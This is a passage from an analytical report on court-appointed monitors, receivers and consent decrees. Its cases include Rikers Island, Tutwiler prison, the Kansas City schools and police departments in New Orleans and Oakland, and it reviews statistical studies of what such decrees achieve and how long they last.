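Swain then considered how to make the city comply. Fines would fall on taxpayers, and the city had already paid $37.2 million in the 2022 fiscal year to settle claims against the department without changing its conduct. Jailing officials would help little. Swain turned to the seven-part test that Henderson had used in California. Its two most important factors are whether prisoners face grave harm and whether milder measures have failed. The others are the risk of further delay, weak leadership, bad faith, wasted resources and whether a receiver would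 be reasonably quick. She made no finding on bad faith but held that the factors as a whole strongly favoured appointing an outsider.

The city proposed giving the job to its own commissioner, whom only Judge Swain could then remove. This would have kept a leader the monitor praised and avoided a second chain of command. But the commissioner would still have reported to the mayor on ordinary business, and Swain wanted someone fully independent. Swain also thought the plaintiffs' plan for a receiver lacked a way to return control to the city.

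Swain's compromise was to create a "remediation manager", who has a receiver's powers over the areas covered by the 18 provisions and answers only to the court. The commissioner still runs the rest of the department. The manager can rewrite policies, discipline guards, hire and deploy staff, and ask the judge to waive legal obstacles, but can't cancel a union contract unilaterally. The manager is meant to achieve substantial compliance with the 18 provisions within three years. To satisfy the Prison Litigation Reform Act, Swain wrote after each power, in almost identical words, that it was narrowly drawn and no broader than necessary.

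The court settled the final terms of the role in December 2025 and, according to the Legal Aid Society, which represents the detainees, rejected most of the city's attempts to narrow them. In its *Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York named Nicholas Deml, a former CIA officer who had run Vermont's prisons from 2021 to 2025. He started work on 30 March 2026, as City & State's *Rikers Island* (2026) reports, 28 months after the plaintiffs asked for a receiver.

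*Court-appointed manager to take over troubled Rikers misconduct investigations* (Kaye) reports that Deml, the Nunez Remediation Manager, took final authority over investigations into guards' misconduct. In his first action plan, he promised to use his powers with restraint and to work with the city where possible (Nunez Remediation Manager, 2026). His consultant counted the department's staff posts, and the monitor called it the first reliable count in more than a decade, according to *Rikers detainees were routinely strip-searched in violation of policy, monitor finds* (Kost, 2026). The department had one of the highest ratios of staff to prisoners in the country but did not know where all its staff were. Much of the expertise gap at Rikers was inside the jails. The court had experienced advisers from the start, but the Nunez Independent Monitor's *Status Report* (2026) found that few of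 the department's own leaders had enough correctional experience to carry out the advisers' recommendations.

Officials continued to restrict what the court's appointees could learn, even under a new mayor and a commissioner committed to reform. On 1 September 2026 the commissioner's chief of staff told department leaders to share no "idea, strategy, or work" with the monitor or manager before briefing the commissioner. The chief of staff also required staff to submit minutes of every conversation with the two teams, but suspended that requirement a day later. *NYC jail reform seemed on track* (Kost 2026) reports that the monitor again learned of this from an anonymous tip. Swain responded with an order reminding the department that the monitor is entitled to speak to any employee in confidence.

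In October the monitor's team discovered a memo from July 2023 that had led guards to strip-search people in one unit whenever they left or returned to their cells, against the department's own policy. Officials should have consulted the monitor before issuing it. Some of the department's leaders said they hadn't known about the memo, so the failure to consult the monitor may have been due to disorder rather than concealment.

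According to the September status report, the constitutional violations persisted and in some cases might have worsened. At least nine people had died in custody in 2026 by late November, when the monitor called the pace of reform "glacial", a word he first used in 2019. He also wrote that Deml and the new commissioner had improved cooperation. Eight months is too short to judge a manager with a three-year target. The city now plans to close Rikers by 2032, according to Scripps News' *Mamdani sets plan to close NYC's notorious Rikers Island jail* (2026).

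### Tutwiler: the monitor moves inside the agency

The Julia Tutwiler Prison for Women in Alabama had a narrower problem. The federal government alleged that the state had subjected women there to continuing sexual abuse and harassment, and in June 2015 a judge approved a consent decree with 44 requirements. The monitor, Kathleen Dennehy, had run the Massachusetts prison system.

When she resigned eight years later, the state was in substantial compliance with 41 requirements and partial compliance with the other three. In *United States of America v. State of Alabama, et al*, Thompson (2023) approved a plan to replace her with an employee of the state's corrections department, supported by a new compliance office. That same month, Swain rebuked New York officials for trying to influence their monitor.

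Alabama's better score fits Sabel and Simon's view that detailed orders work best when the bad practices are few and easy to describe. The support is weak because Tutwiler is one prison and differs from Rikers in almost every other way. The 41 passes also show only that the state took the required steps. Thompson gives no count of assaults before and after the decree, and such a count would be hard to interpret because women who trust a complaints system may report more abuse even as less occurs.

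An internal monitor costs less and leaves the agency with a habit of checking itself, but she audits her own employer. The order therefore let federal lawyers keep visiting the prison, speak privately with the women held there and comment on each report before it reached the judge. The 41 requirements had to be monitored for at least two more six-month periods before the parties could seek to drop them, and the other three needed three consecutive periods of substantial compliance. Either side could ask for an outside monitor again, and repeated delays in giving documents to the federal government would be sufficient reason to bring one back.

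## Case histories from schools and police departments

Courts supervising school districts and police departments have had less control over the people involved than courts supervising prisons. Prisoners have to stay when a judge changes how a prison is run, but families can leave a school district, and police officers do most of their work on streets where no monitor is watching.

### From *Brown II* to the release standards

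*Brown v. Board of Education* declared segregated public schools unconstitutional in 1954 but did not order a remedy. A year later, in *Brown II*, the Supreme Court told local school boards to end segregation "with all deliberate speed" and assigned federal trial judges to supervise them. The ruling set no deadline and did not describe what a desegregated school system would look like. Most southern boards did as little as they could. In 1964 only about 2% of black pupils in the South attended a majority-white school.

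That year Congress passed the Civil Rights Act, which let the Justice Department sue segregated districts and federal agencies withhold money from them. The Court also became more demanding. New Kent County in Virginia had two schools and let families choose between them. After three years no white child had chosen the black school, and about 85% of the county's black children were still in it. In *Green v. County School Board* (1968) the Court told the county to produce a plan that worked and to remove segregation "root and branch". It named the parts of a school system that a judge should examine: pupils, teachers, other staff, transport, extracurricular activities and buildings. Judges used these as a checklist for decades.

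The school board in Charlotte, North Carolina, kept submitting desegregation plans that the trial judge found inadequate, so he appointed an education professor, John Finger, to help draw one up. The Supreme Court upheld the judge's order, including its use of buses and redrawn attendance zones, in *Swann v. Charlotte-Mecklenburg Board of Education* (1971). By 1972 more than a third of black pupils in the South were in majority-white schools. Districts were by then under pressure from both court orders and the threat of losing federal money, so it is unclear how much judges achieved alone. But there had been almost no progress in the ten years after *Brown II*, when judges had only vague instructions and little help from Congress or the president.

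In *Milliken v. Bradley* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a judge could not include Detroit's suburbs in a desegregation plan without proof that official discrimination had caused segregation between the city and those suburbs. White families could therefore move to suburbs that a desegregation order did not cover. The same limit on judges later mattered in Kansas City.

Until the 1990s, the Court said little about how supervision should end. In *Board of Education of Oklahoma City v. Dowell* (1991), it held that a judge should release a district that had obeyed the decree in good faith and removed the "vestiges", or lasting effects, of segregation "to the extent practicable". This was a much weaker requirement than the earlier "root and branch". *Freeman v. Pitts* (1992), a case from Georgia, let judges release a district in stages. For each area, the judge would consider whether the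 district had complied, whether control of that area was still needed to secure compliance elsewhere, and whether the district had shown good faith towards the whole decree. Lawyers call a district that meets the standard "unitary".

### What the judge ordered in Kansas City

In 1977 the school district of Kansas City, Missouri, and several pupils sued the state, the surrounding suburban districts and some federal agencies. Judge Russell Clark made the district a defendant instead. After a seven-and-a-half-month trial, he ruled in 1984 that the state and the district had operated segregated schools within the city, and he dismissed the claims against the suburbs. The district's enrolment was 68.3% black, and 25 of its schools were at least 90% black. Because of *Milliken*, Clark couldn't order suburban pupils into the city, so he tried to attract them.

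In *Jenkins v. State of Missouri* (1985), Judge Clark ordered smaller classes, full-day kindergarten, summer school and tutoring, and told the district to reach AAA, the state's highest rating. In 1986 he approved a plan to turn every middle and high school and half the elementary schools into magnet schools, which offer special subjects to attract students from other areas. He rejected the state's proposal for cheaper building repairs, partly because mismatched carpets and paint would put off suburban parents. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Missouri v. Jenkins* (1995) lists some of what the district got instead, including a planetarium, a 25-acre farm, greenhouses, swimming pools and television studios. Clark also ordered pay rises, at first for teachers and eventually for all but three of about 5,000 employees.

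By 1995 the magnet programme had cost more than $448 million, building work more than $540 million, general educational programmes $220 million and salaries $200 million. The district's running costs per pupil were $9,412 by one calculation and $7,665 by its own, compared with $2,854 to $5,956 in the suburbs. Clark (1997), in *Jenkins v. State of Mo*, put the total at $1.8 billion, two-thirds of it from the state.

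The remaining money came from local taxpayers, who had not approved a school tax increase since 1969. Clark nearly doubled the district's property tax in 1987. Three years later the Supreme Court ruled that he should have ordered the district to raise the tax instead of raising it himself.

Chayes had expected the two sides in such cases to test each other's evidence. In Kansas City the district was a defendant, but it wanted the same things as the plaintiffs and kept proposing more expensive programmes. Only the state, which paid most of the bill, had a strong reason to object. Clark said he had "allowed the District planners to dream". By 1997 he suspected the state and the district of cooperating to keep a court-ordered tax that neither legislators nor voters would have to defend. Releasing the district entirely would have cut its budget by about half.

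### Results for the pupils

The plaintiffs' lawyer and his experts had told Clark that tens of thousands of white pupils would come from the suburbs, according to Education Next's *Money and Good Intentions Won’t Fix Our Schools*. But *A Hard Lesson For Kansas City’s Troubled Schools* (Gewertz, 2000) reported that 1,500 to 2,000 enrolled each year, and most left after a year. About 20 years after the Supreme Court's ruling, the district's enrolment was 9% white, Janovy reported for the local public radio station.

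Accounts differ on whether test scores rose. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Arthur Benson, said that scores on one standard test had risen slightly for a while. Ciotti, whose critique for the Cato Institute became the standard conservative account, wrote that scores did not rise. The state's expert told Clark in 1997 that the gap between black and white pupils was about ten points, on a scale where the median pupil scores 50, and had been fairly constant for ten years.

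The AAA rating was a poor guide to any of this, because the district had earned it in the 1987–88 school year largely by meeting standards for resources such as class size. In a 1999 review by the state, the district met the standards for resources and teaching processes but failed all 11 indicators of pupils' performance, and the state decided to withdraw its accreditation. Under the new measures, the district got no credit for a fall in its high school dropout rate from 14.5% to 9% in five years, because the five-year average exceeded the state's limit by half a percentage point.

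The court did have people who understood schools. Eugene Eubanks, an education professor, led a monitoring committee that repeatedly urged the court and the parties to pay more attention to the curriculum and teacher training. He told Gewertz that the usual answer was "we're working on it". The district had its 19th superintendent in 30 years. Benson said the district misspent $9 million a year on training so dull that many teachers took sick days to avoid it. He regretted having done "all the easy but expensive things" while neglecting how teachers taught, which is much harder to put into an enforceable order than a new building is.

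The Kansas City case, often cited as proof that money doesn't improve schools, is weaker evidence than critics suggest, because the district's population was changing and there was no comparable district without the money. The National Education Policy Center's *Come With Me… If You Wanna Go To Kansas City?* calls the tales of the city's failure largely urban legend, and pupils got 15 new schools and 54 renovated ones. But the case is good evidence that the judge's central prediction, about suburban families, was wrong, and that he kept spending on it for years.

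### Why the Supreme Court cut the order back

In 1995 the Court ruled by five votes to four that Clark had exceeded his authority. A remedy must correct the violation it is meant to address, and Clark had found segregation only within the city. He was using magnet schools and pay rises to move pupils between districts, which *Milliken* did not allow him to order directly. Chief Justice Rehnquist added that the goal of making the district more attractive had no natural limit, since almost any spending might persuade another family to enrol.

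Clark had also kept the state paying because pupils at many grade levels were still "at or below" national norms. Rehnquist rejected that test because poverty and other causes outside the schools also affect scores, and Clark had never worked out how much of the shortfall was due to segregation. Justice Souter, dissenting, complained that the majority had reopened the scope of the whole remedy without warning the pupils' lawyers.

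Justice Thomas agreed with the majority and went further, citing Fuller and Horowitz to argue that federal courts can't gather enough information to write effective decrees for schools, and that a judge should issue a single order wherever possible rather than keep revising one. The Kansas City case supports his complaint about information. It is weaker evidence against Sabel and Simon's experimentalist decrees, which Thomas's advice would largely rule out, because Clark revised his orders every year without ever setting an achievement goal he could use to judge whether the revisions were working.

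He tried to supply one in 1997. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, he found that 26% of the ten-point gap, or 2.6 points, was a vestige of segregation. He released the state in return for about $320 million and kept supervising the district. Another judge dismissed the case in 1999, but an appeals court revived it. At a hearing in 2003, an economist testified that the gap had shrunk, in small part because some low-scoring black pupils and high-scoring white pupils had left for charter schools, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *K.C. schools say achievement gap closed*. Supervision ended later that year, 26 years after the suit began.

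### Closing the old school orders

More than a hundred school districts were still under desegregation orders in Justice Department cases when Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. That April, the department and the state of Louisiana ended the 1966 case against Plaquemines Parish. In 1975 a judge had found the district integrated and planned to monitor it for another year, but he died and nobody closed the case. The case is an example of the forgotten injunctions that Parkin described.

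In similar cases the federal government has argued that desegregation orders burden districts with paperwork about a problem they solved long ago. Civil rights lawyers reply that some of these districts still have schools divided by race, and that an open case lets families challenge a new boundary or school closure without filing a new suit. In Concordia Parish, also in Louisiana, a judge refused to let the federal and state governments close a case just because they both agreed to, and the state appealed. The disagreement is partly about who has to prove what, since *Dowell* requires a district to show that it has complied, while a dismissal by agreement ends the case without that proof.

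### The 1994 police statute

Injunctions against police departments were harder to get. In 1976 Los Angeles officers choked a motorist, Adolph Lyons, until he lost consciousness. He asked for an injunction against the use of chokeholds. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't seek one because he had not shown that officers were likely to choke him again, though he could still sue for damages. A department could therefore continue a practice and pay damages for it without any court ordering it to stop.

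In 1991 a bystander filmed Los Angeles officers beating a motorist, Rodney King. Congress responded with a section of the 1994 crime act that lets the Attorney General sue over a "pattern or practice of conduct by law enforcement officers" that violates constitutional or federal rights. Math (2022), in *Examples of Structural Remedies and Reforms*, explains that the government can ask the court to declare the conduct unlawful and to order changes. The government doesn't have to show that a particular person will suffer the same injury again. But the statute does not require the Attorney General to sue, so one who dislikes such suits can stop bringing them.

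### Los Angeles, Oakland and New Orleans

The Los Angeles decree followed the Rampart scandal, in which an officer caught stealing cocaine described how members of an anti-gang unit framed and beat suspects. A judge approved the decree in 2001. In New Orleans, the Justice Department reported in 2011 that officers used unlawful force, made unlawful stops and failed to investigate sexual assaults. The resulting decree took effect in 2013 and had 492 paragraphs. The city had agreed to the decree but then tried to back out, partly because of the cost, and an appeals court held the city to the agreement.

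Oakland's case was different because private plaintiffs brought it. In 2000 a rookie officer reported that colleagues known as the "Riders" were beating people and planting evidence. The city settled with 119 plaintiffs in 2003 for about $11 million and promised 51 reforms. Criminal juries convicted none of the three officers who stood trial, and a fourth fled.

All three courts found outsiders who knew policing. William Bratton, a former New York police commissioner, was advising the Los Angeles monitor before the city recruited him as police chief in 2002. In New Orleans, a law firm led the monitoring. The Office of the Consent Decree Monitor's *Final Report of the Consent Decree Monitor* (2025) says the team started with "no roadmap". The team spent about two years rewriting policies with the department and the federal government before it could measure much.

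By 2012 the plaintiffs in the Oakland police case were asking for a receiver. Judge Thelton Henderson, who had already put one in charge of medical care in California's prisons, approved a compromise: a "compliance director" who could overrule the police chief on matters connected to the settlement and seek the chief's removal. In 2014 Henderson gave that job to the existing monitor, Robert Warshaw, who then had to assess reforms he could also direct. This is a stronger version of the conflict Barge and colleagues describe when a monitor helps to draft a policy.

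The departments repeatedly had trouble with software. Each was supposed to use computer records to spot officers whose uses of force or complaints against them suggested a problem. The Los Angeles system arrived years late. New Orleans still had no working system when its decree ended, despite repeated reports from the monitor. Its misconduct investigators were also not using the software they already had to track deadlines. The monitors knew what the systems should do, but a city with little money and slow purchasing rules still had to build or buy them.

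Supervision lasted 12 years in Los Angeles, counting a lighter transitional stage after 2009, and 12 years in New Orleans. It lasted 23 years in Oakland, which has about as many people as New Orleans. The decree in East Haven, Connecticut, a small town whose officers had targeted Latino drivers, ended after five years. Turnover among chiefs probably contributed to Oakland's delay. Bratton ran the Los Angeles department for seven years, while Oakland had 16 chiefs during its oversight. One of them, Anne Kirkpatrick, was fired in 2020 and was later leading the New Orleans department when its decree ended. Because she worked under both decrees, good leadership can't fully explain why New Orleans finished sooner.

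The results are best documented in New Orleans. Before the decree, the city reported very few sexual assaults because officers systematically misclassified them. The department has since added investigators and moved the records into an electronic database, but in 2025 the monitor still found unreliable data and missing follow-up reports. Weekly inspections of stops and searches, which began in 2021, helped the department reach high compliance rates. Many of the remaining failures were paperwork errors, such as recording a lawful search after an arrest as a pat-down. These judgments come from a monitor that helped write the reforms. The monitor also acknowledges that crime and politics affect how much force officers use. In Los Angeles, serious uses of force also fell during the decree, while crime was falling.

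Oakland shows that a police department can quickly fall out of compliance. In 2022 the department began a one-year trial period meant to lead to release from oversight, but early the next year the city fired its chief after an investigation into how the department had handled an officer's misconduct. In May 2026 Warshaw found the department in compliance with all 51 reforms for the first time. By September it was no longer finishing the required 85% of serious misconduct investigations within 180 days, ABC News' *Judge ends federal oversight of Oakland police department after 23 years* (2026) reports. *Police Oversight Figures Share Recollections of OPD's Troubling Past* (Yassin, 2026) adds that officers killed a suspect during the same months, the second such killing in a year.

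Some civil rights groups asked Judge William Orrick to wait at least another year before ending the case. The plaintiffs' lawyers acknowledged the missed target but did not oppose release, and on 29 September he ended the case, saying that the court should "get out of the way". The decision was reasonable if the late cases were mostly complicated shootings, as the chief said. It also meant ending 23 years of work on the basis of four months of full compliance.

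### The argument among participants

Jonathan Smith, who ran the Justice Department section that handled these cases from 2010 to 2015, argued that no single reform succeeds alone. Better training does little if supervisors ignore violations, and supervisors can't act without reliable records. A decree can require all of these reforms together and keep requiring them after the mayor and chief leave. Jonathan Aronie, the lead monitor in New Orleans, remembered residents insisting in 2013 that the department would never change. He argued that officers had gained too, through clearer policies, better training and fairer discipline. He also saw several apparent attempts by City Hall to interfere in police affairs, which an outside monitor could report to a judge without risking his career.

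LaToya Cantrell, mayor of New Orleans from 2018, became a prominent critic of the city's decree. When the city asked to end it in 2022, she said it overloaded officers with paperwork and punished them so readily that they were leaving. Critics in Oakland pointed out that the monitor's fees stopped only when he certified success, which gave him a reason to keep finding fault. Even if the monitor is honest, a city paying for 20 years of reports will reasonably want someone else to check whether the remaining failures matter.

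In 2025 the Justice Department itself adopted the critics' arguments. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads its civil rights division, said that decrees transfer control of policing from local communities to unelected officials. The department also argued that some federal investigators had treated racial disparities in police statistics as proof of discrimination. The local control argument is weakest in New Orleans, where local officials were in charge while detectives misfiled rape reports for years. It is much stronger in Oakland, where officials elected long after the Riders scandal inherited a settlement meant to last about five years.

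Other critics think courts leave too early. Cat Brooks, who runs a group that campaigns against police violence in Oakland, asked for more independent oversight when the case ended. John Burris, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, said what mattered was whether the reforms would last without the court.

### When the plaintiff changes its mind

Police killed Breonna Taylor in Louisville in March 2020 and George Floyd in Minneapolis that May. The Justice Department investigated both cities' police departments, published findings of unlawful force and discrimination in 2023, and signed consent decrees with Louisville in December 2024 and Minneapolis in January 2025. Neither judge had approved the decree when the administration changed. On 21 May 2025 the Justice Department asked to dismiss both cases and withdrew its findings about six other police forces. The Minneapolis judge granted the request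 within a week, and the Louisville judge did so at the end of the year.

Neither police department had persuaded a court that it had solved the problems. The investigators' evidence had not changed since January, but the plaintiff, the federal government, had new leadership. A similar change had ended differently in Baltimore in 2017, when the first Trump administration asked for more time to review a decree that the parties had already signed. The judge refused to wait and approved it. A decree is much safer once a judge has approved it, because the government then needs a court's permission to end it.

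Even a signed decree is weaker when the plaintiff wants it to end. WWNO (2025) reported that in January 2025 Judge Susie Morgan approved a two-year trial period for the New Orleans police decree instead of ending it at once. The city appealed. By October the city and the Trump administration both wanted the decree to end, according to Audacy's *Judge agrees to end NOPD consent decree*. *Federal Oversight of New Orleans Police Force Ends after 12 Years* (2025) reports that Morgan ended it in November, ten months into the trial period, with some of the planned work unfinished. She called the department "a transformed agency", and her monitor agreed that it had changed greatly. But when both parties want a case to end, no one with a right to argue in court is left to dispute the evidence.

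Oakland's private plaintiffs kept their case going through five presidencies. States can also pursue these cases without federal support. Illinois sued Chicago after the federal government lost interest in a decree there, and a judge approved a state decree in 2019. A new administration could drop a federal suit against an AI company, just as it could drop a federal police case. One election would be less likely to end a suit brought by several states or by injured users.

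Minneapolis had this kind of protection through its settlement with Minnesota's human rights department, which a state judge approved in 2023. The settlement covers many of the same issues as the abandoned federal decree and has its own independent evaluator. The mayor also promised to carry out the federal reforms. Louisville had no state decree. Its mayor adopted a local plan based largely on the federal one and promised to hire an independent monitor, but a later mayor can cancel the plan without a judge's approval.

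## Statistical studies of what decrees achieve and how long they last

The New Orleans police department changed a great deal during its 12 years under a decree, but so did many departments that had no decree. Researchers therefore try to isolate the effect of a court order by comparing institutions under one with similar institutions that had none or came under one at a different time. They have decades of data on schools and prisons and much less on police.

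### Why bad places may improve anyway

Courts tend to intervene in institutions that are already the worst, so simply comparing supervised jails with other jails would make supervision look harmful. This is called selection bias. Comparing each institution with its own past avoids this bias but creates another problem.

Suppose that 100 police departments each average ten shootings a year, and that differences from year to year are due to chance. The federal government investigates the five departments with the most shootings last year, which would typically have had about 17 each. Even if nothing changed, those five would average ten the next year because of regression to the mean, and a study comparing the two years would attribute the fall of about 40% to the investigation.

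The better studies therefore compare how outcomes changed in places with and without court orders. If deaths fall by 15% in states under court order and by 5% elsewhere over the same years, researchers attribute about ten percentage points of the decline to the orders. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the orders, so researchers usually check whether they did so beforehand.

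The supervised institution often keeps the records that studies rely on, and no method of comparison can correct for bad records. If a jail's staff stop reporting stabbings, the jail will look safer in any statistical model. Findings based on census returns, deaths or court filings therefore deserve more trust.

### School orders and adult lives

The evidence that court orders helped people is strongest for schools. *Desegregation and Black Dropout Rates* (Guryan, 2004) used the 1970 and 1980 censuses to study districts that adopted desegregation plans between those years. The plans reduced black pupils' dropout rate by two to three percentage points over the decade, and white pupils' rate did not change significantly.

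Johnson (2011), in *Long-run Impacts of School Desegregation & School Quality on Adult Attainments*, followed pupils into middle age. He used a national survey that has tracked the same families since 1968, with a sample of 9,156 people born between 1945 and 1968. They came from 645 districts that all eventually came under a desegregation order, so he could compare people by how many of their school years came after the order. Someone who was already 18 when it arrived got no benefit from it, while a younger neighbour might have had ten years of schooling under it.

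Among black pupils, five more years under an order raised the chance of finishing high school by 14.5 percentage points and adult wages by about 15%, and lowered the chance of being poor in any given year by 11 percentage points. Johnson found no significant effects on white pupils.

These estimates depend on the timing of the orders being close to random. Johnson argues that it was, because civil rights lawyers sued first where they expected to win, and cases then took unpredictable lengths of time. He also compared siblings who had spent different numbers of years in desegregated schools and found a similar pattern. He found no gains among pupils in districts where desegregation suits had failed, which suggests that the orders produced the results, rather than something else happening in places with lawsuits.

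Some of Johnson's estimates are hard to take at face value. He estimated that starting desegregated schooling in the elementary years cut a black pupil's chance of ever going to jail or prison by 22 percentage points, although only 8% of the black people in his sample ever went. Anstreicher, Fletcher and Thompson (2022), in *The Long Run Impacts of Court-Ordered Desegregation*, note that he had fewer than 4,500 black respondents spread over more than 600 districts, or about seven per district.

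Their own study used census records for several million people, linked to Social Security files that gave each person's county of birth. It covered 187 racially mixed districts with at least 15,000 pupils, which taught 60% of the country's black public-school pupils in 1968. They compared black southerners who were under five when an order took effect with those who were 17. The younger group scored 0.3 standard deviations higher on an index of education and skills, and about 0.5 higher on an index of economic self-sufficiency. If scores follow a bell curve, those gains would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd on the first index and the 69th on the second. Outcomes showed no trend among people who were 17 to 24 when the order took effect, as expected if schooling caused the gains.

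Outside the South, Anstreicher and colleagues found largely no effect. Orders there had also done much less to change which schools pupils attended, how much those schools spent or how many pupils each teacher had.

Johnson found that black pupils gained more where school spending rose more, and that their gains had no clear relation to how much racial mixing the order produced. These findings seem to conflict with Kansas City, where a judge ordered heavy spending and test scores barely moved. But the southern orders reached children whom officials had deliberately given worse schools, and the researchers measured earnings decades later. The Kansas City evidence is mostly test scores from a shrinking district that got its money in the late 1980s. It gives reason to doubt that spending works everywhere, but it is weak evidence that school orders generally failed.

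The statistics also show the slow start seen in the case histories. Johnson reports that districts whose first order came before 1965 took more than ten years, on average, to carry out a major plan. After 1965, when judges had the backing of the Civil Rights Act, the delay fell to one or two years.

### What happens after a court leaves

Supreme Court rulings in the early 1990s made it easier to end school desegregation orders, which gave researchers a second natural experiment. Chalkbeat's *When school districts resegregate, more black and Hispanic students drop out* reports that 480 districts with at least 2,000 pupils were under an order in 1991 and courts had released 214 of them by 2010.

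*Post Brown vs. the Board of Education* (Lutz, 2005) found that releasing school districts from court desegregation orders led to a gradual, moderate rise in segregation. *Brown Fades* (Reardon and colleagues, 2012) compared more than 200 released districts with districts still under order and found a similar result, with larger increases in the South and in elementary schools. According to Chalkbeat, a study by David Liebowitz found that dropout rates among black and Hispanic pupils rose immediately after release and stayed higher.

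Release isn't random either, because judges may release districts that are ready to manage alone or districts whose leaders are impatient to drop their plans. Still, the studies have similar findings, and one would expect segregation to rise gradually as officials redraw attendance zones. The studies suggest that many districts complied because a court was supervising them. A judge who ends a case after one or two good years, as in Oakland, is relying on the defendant to keep complying without supervision, which these districts often failed to do.

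### Prison orders and crowding

Boylan and Mocan (2014), in *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Prison Reform*, studied the 12 states, including Texas and Alabama, whose entire prison systems came under federal court order between 1970 and 1985. They compared those states with the other states from 1951 to 2006, allowing for income, unemployment, population and each state's long-term trend.

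Before 1980 the orders had large effects. Spending rose, prisons held fewer people, and deaths per prisoner fell by 20%, or about six fewer deaths a year in an average state. Boylan and Mocan estimated how much each effect changed after 1980, when civil rights groups had less money for these suits and judges issued narrower orders. The second column of the table shows the earlier effect plus this change.

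| Effect of a statewide prison order | Up to 1980 | After 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs per prisoner | +27% | about +16% |
| Building and equipment costs per prisoner | +200% | about +42%, but could be zero |
| Deaths per prisoner | −20% | about −1% |
| Prisoners per resident | −12% | about zero |
| Cash welfare per resident | −22% | about −7% |

The fall in deaths that the study found under prison orders comes almost entirely from the 1970s. Its estimate for the period after 1980 is imprecise, so later orders may have saved some lives too, but the study gives little evidence that they did. It also couldn't adjust the death rates for prisoners' ages.

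Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the rise in spending. Four years before the orders, the 12 states spent about 72% as much per prisoner as other states, after adjusting for income. That figure rose to about 87% in the year of the order and 102% two years later. Spending did not dip just before the orders, as it would have if judges had acted at a low point.

The welfare result supports two of the older criticisms of structural remedies. State revenue did not rise, and Boylan and Mocan found that the money for prisons came from cash payments to poor families. Those families were not in court, which is the problem Horowitz warned about. The cuts also outlasted the orders, as did the higher prison spending. Federal welfare rules changed often in this period and could account for some of the fall in payments, though the result held when the researchers varied their methods.

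Prison crowding litigation may also have harmed people outside the courtroom by increasing crime. Levitt (1995), in *The Effect of Prison Population Size on Crime Rates*, used crowding suits to estimate how imprisonment affects crime. He calculated that each one-prisoner reduction due to litigation led to about 15 more crimes a year. He put the cost of those crimes at about $45,000, compared with roughly $30,000 to keep someone in prison.

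Levitt's method works only if lawsuits over prison crowding affect crime solely by changing the number of prisoners. That is doubtful, since rising crime can fill prisons and help cause the lawsuits. If Boylan and Mocan are right that the court orders led states to cut welfare spending, the orders may also have affected crime by making poor families poorer.

Both studies relied on orders against whole state systems. Guetzkow and Schoon (2015), in *If You Build It, They Will Fill It*, looked at a much wider set of cases. They found 80 federal suits over crowding, filed between 1969 and 1996, and the plaintiffs had won some relief in 70 of them. They measured what changed in each state during the years after a ruling or settlement.

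States responded by building, and capital spending on prisons rose by $1.35 per resident in the first year and a further $1.88 in the second, which were large increases compared with the average of $7.71. States did not admit fewer prisoners or release more. Crowding did not fall at any point from one to five years after the court acted, and Guetzkow and Schoon found some signs that imprisonment rose.

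Guetzkow and Schoon found a small drop in measured prison crowding in the same year as a court ruling. The drop came entirely from increases in "rated capacity", the number of prisoners that officials say a system can hold, and those increases were unrelated to spending on new buildings. Guetzkow and Schoon think officials probably relabelled existing space, for example by counting single cells as double. Florida put up wooden shacks with extra cots to raise its official bed count, but prisoners did not sleep in them.

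Guetzkow and Schoon explain their findings by arguing that prison officials helped define success. Judges did not know how much space a prisoner needed, so they adopted professional standards, most often the American Correctional Association's 60 square feet per person. Officials could then use the court order to win larger budgets from reluctant legislators. Kansas City's school district used its judge in much the same way. Professional standards help a court that lacks expertise, but relying on them also gives the profession some control over what counts as compliance.

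The prison studies conflict less than they seem to. Guetzkow and Schoon's crowding figures begin in 1982, and Boylan and Mocan also found no effect on the number of prisoners after 1980. Both studies are consistent with the first sweeping orders having changed prisons a great deal and later ones much less. That decline helps to explain why the case histories give a different impression, as does their focus on statewide cases, which make up only about 15% of the crowding suits. California's court-ordered population limit is an exception to the later pattern.

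### Police investigations and decrees

There is less research on police decrees. Powell, Meitl and Worrall (2017) studied federal civil rights suits against 23 police departments that agreed to decrees between 1990 and 2013. People can file these suits without the department's help, so the measure does not depend on police records. The risk of a suit fell by as much as 36% on average, usually while the decree was in force, according to Improving Police's *Federal Consent Decrees Do They Work* (2017). The Crime and Justice Research Alliance, summarising the study, adds that the benefit may not last.

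The 36% figure is a maximum, and the study calls the reduction "modest". All 23 departments had attracted federal attention, which makes them comparable, but the study can't show how they would have fared without that attention. The number of suits also depends on more than police conduct. A decree may encourage residents to complain to the department instead of suing, or publicity about the decree may bring in more plaintiffs.

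Goh found in *Going Local* (2020) that federal agreements with a court-appointed monitor were associated with about 29% fewer killings by police. Killings are hard to hide, but they are also rare in any one city. A few bad years can therefore bring in federal investigators, and a return to ordinary numbers can then look like the agreement's success.

In *Policing the Police* (2020), Devi and Fryer examined whether federal and state investigations of police departments affect crime. Most investigations were followed by small falls in homicide and total crime. But in five cities where the investigation followed a widely publicised incident of deadly force, they estimated almost 900 additional homicides and 34,000 additional serious crimes over two years. They attribute the increase to officers doing less police work. In Chicago, recorded contacts between police and civilians fell by almost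 90% in the month after the investigation was announced.

This is a serious possible cost, and it would not have been visible in the histories of New Orleans and Los Angeles. But the evidence comes from five cities, and the study measured the effect of investigations, which can start years before a decree takes effect. The incident and the investigation also came close together, so the effect of the investigation is hard to separate from that of the public anger that prompted it. The study is a good reason to watch how officers behave when an investigation begins, but it is much weaker evidence about the effects of a monitor working with a department for ten years.

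The Justice Department views its record more favourably. Its *Review of the Use of Monitors in Civil Settlement Agreements* (2021) cites a Harvard study of Los Angeles, which found that residents became more satisfied with the police and officers used serious force less often while serious crime fell. It also cites a Vera Institute study that called Pittsburgh's decree a success. Each study covers a single city, so neither can rule out that the city would have improved without a decree. The department's other main source was more than 50 meetings with monitors, police chiefs, officials and campaigners. These people are well placed to explain how a decree works, but many had helped to run one and may not have judged the results impartially.

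### How long supervision lasts

The 12 statewide prison orders lasted about 17 years on average. The shortest, in South Carolina, ran for 11 years and the longest, in Mississippi, for 26. These figures exclude the years of litigation before the court's decision. They probably overstate the length of an ordinary prison order, because a single jail is easier to fix than a state system.

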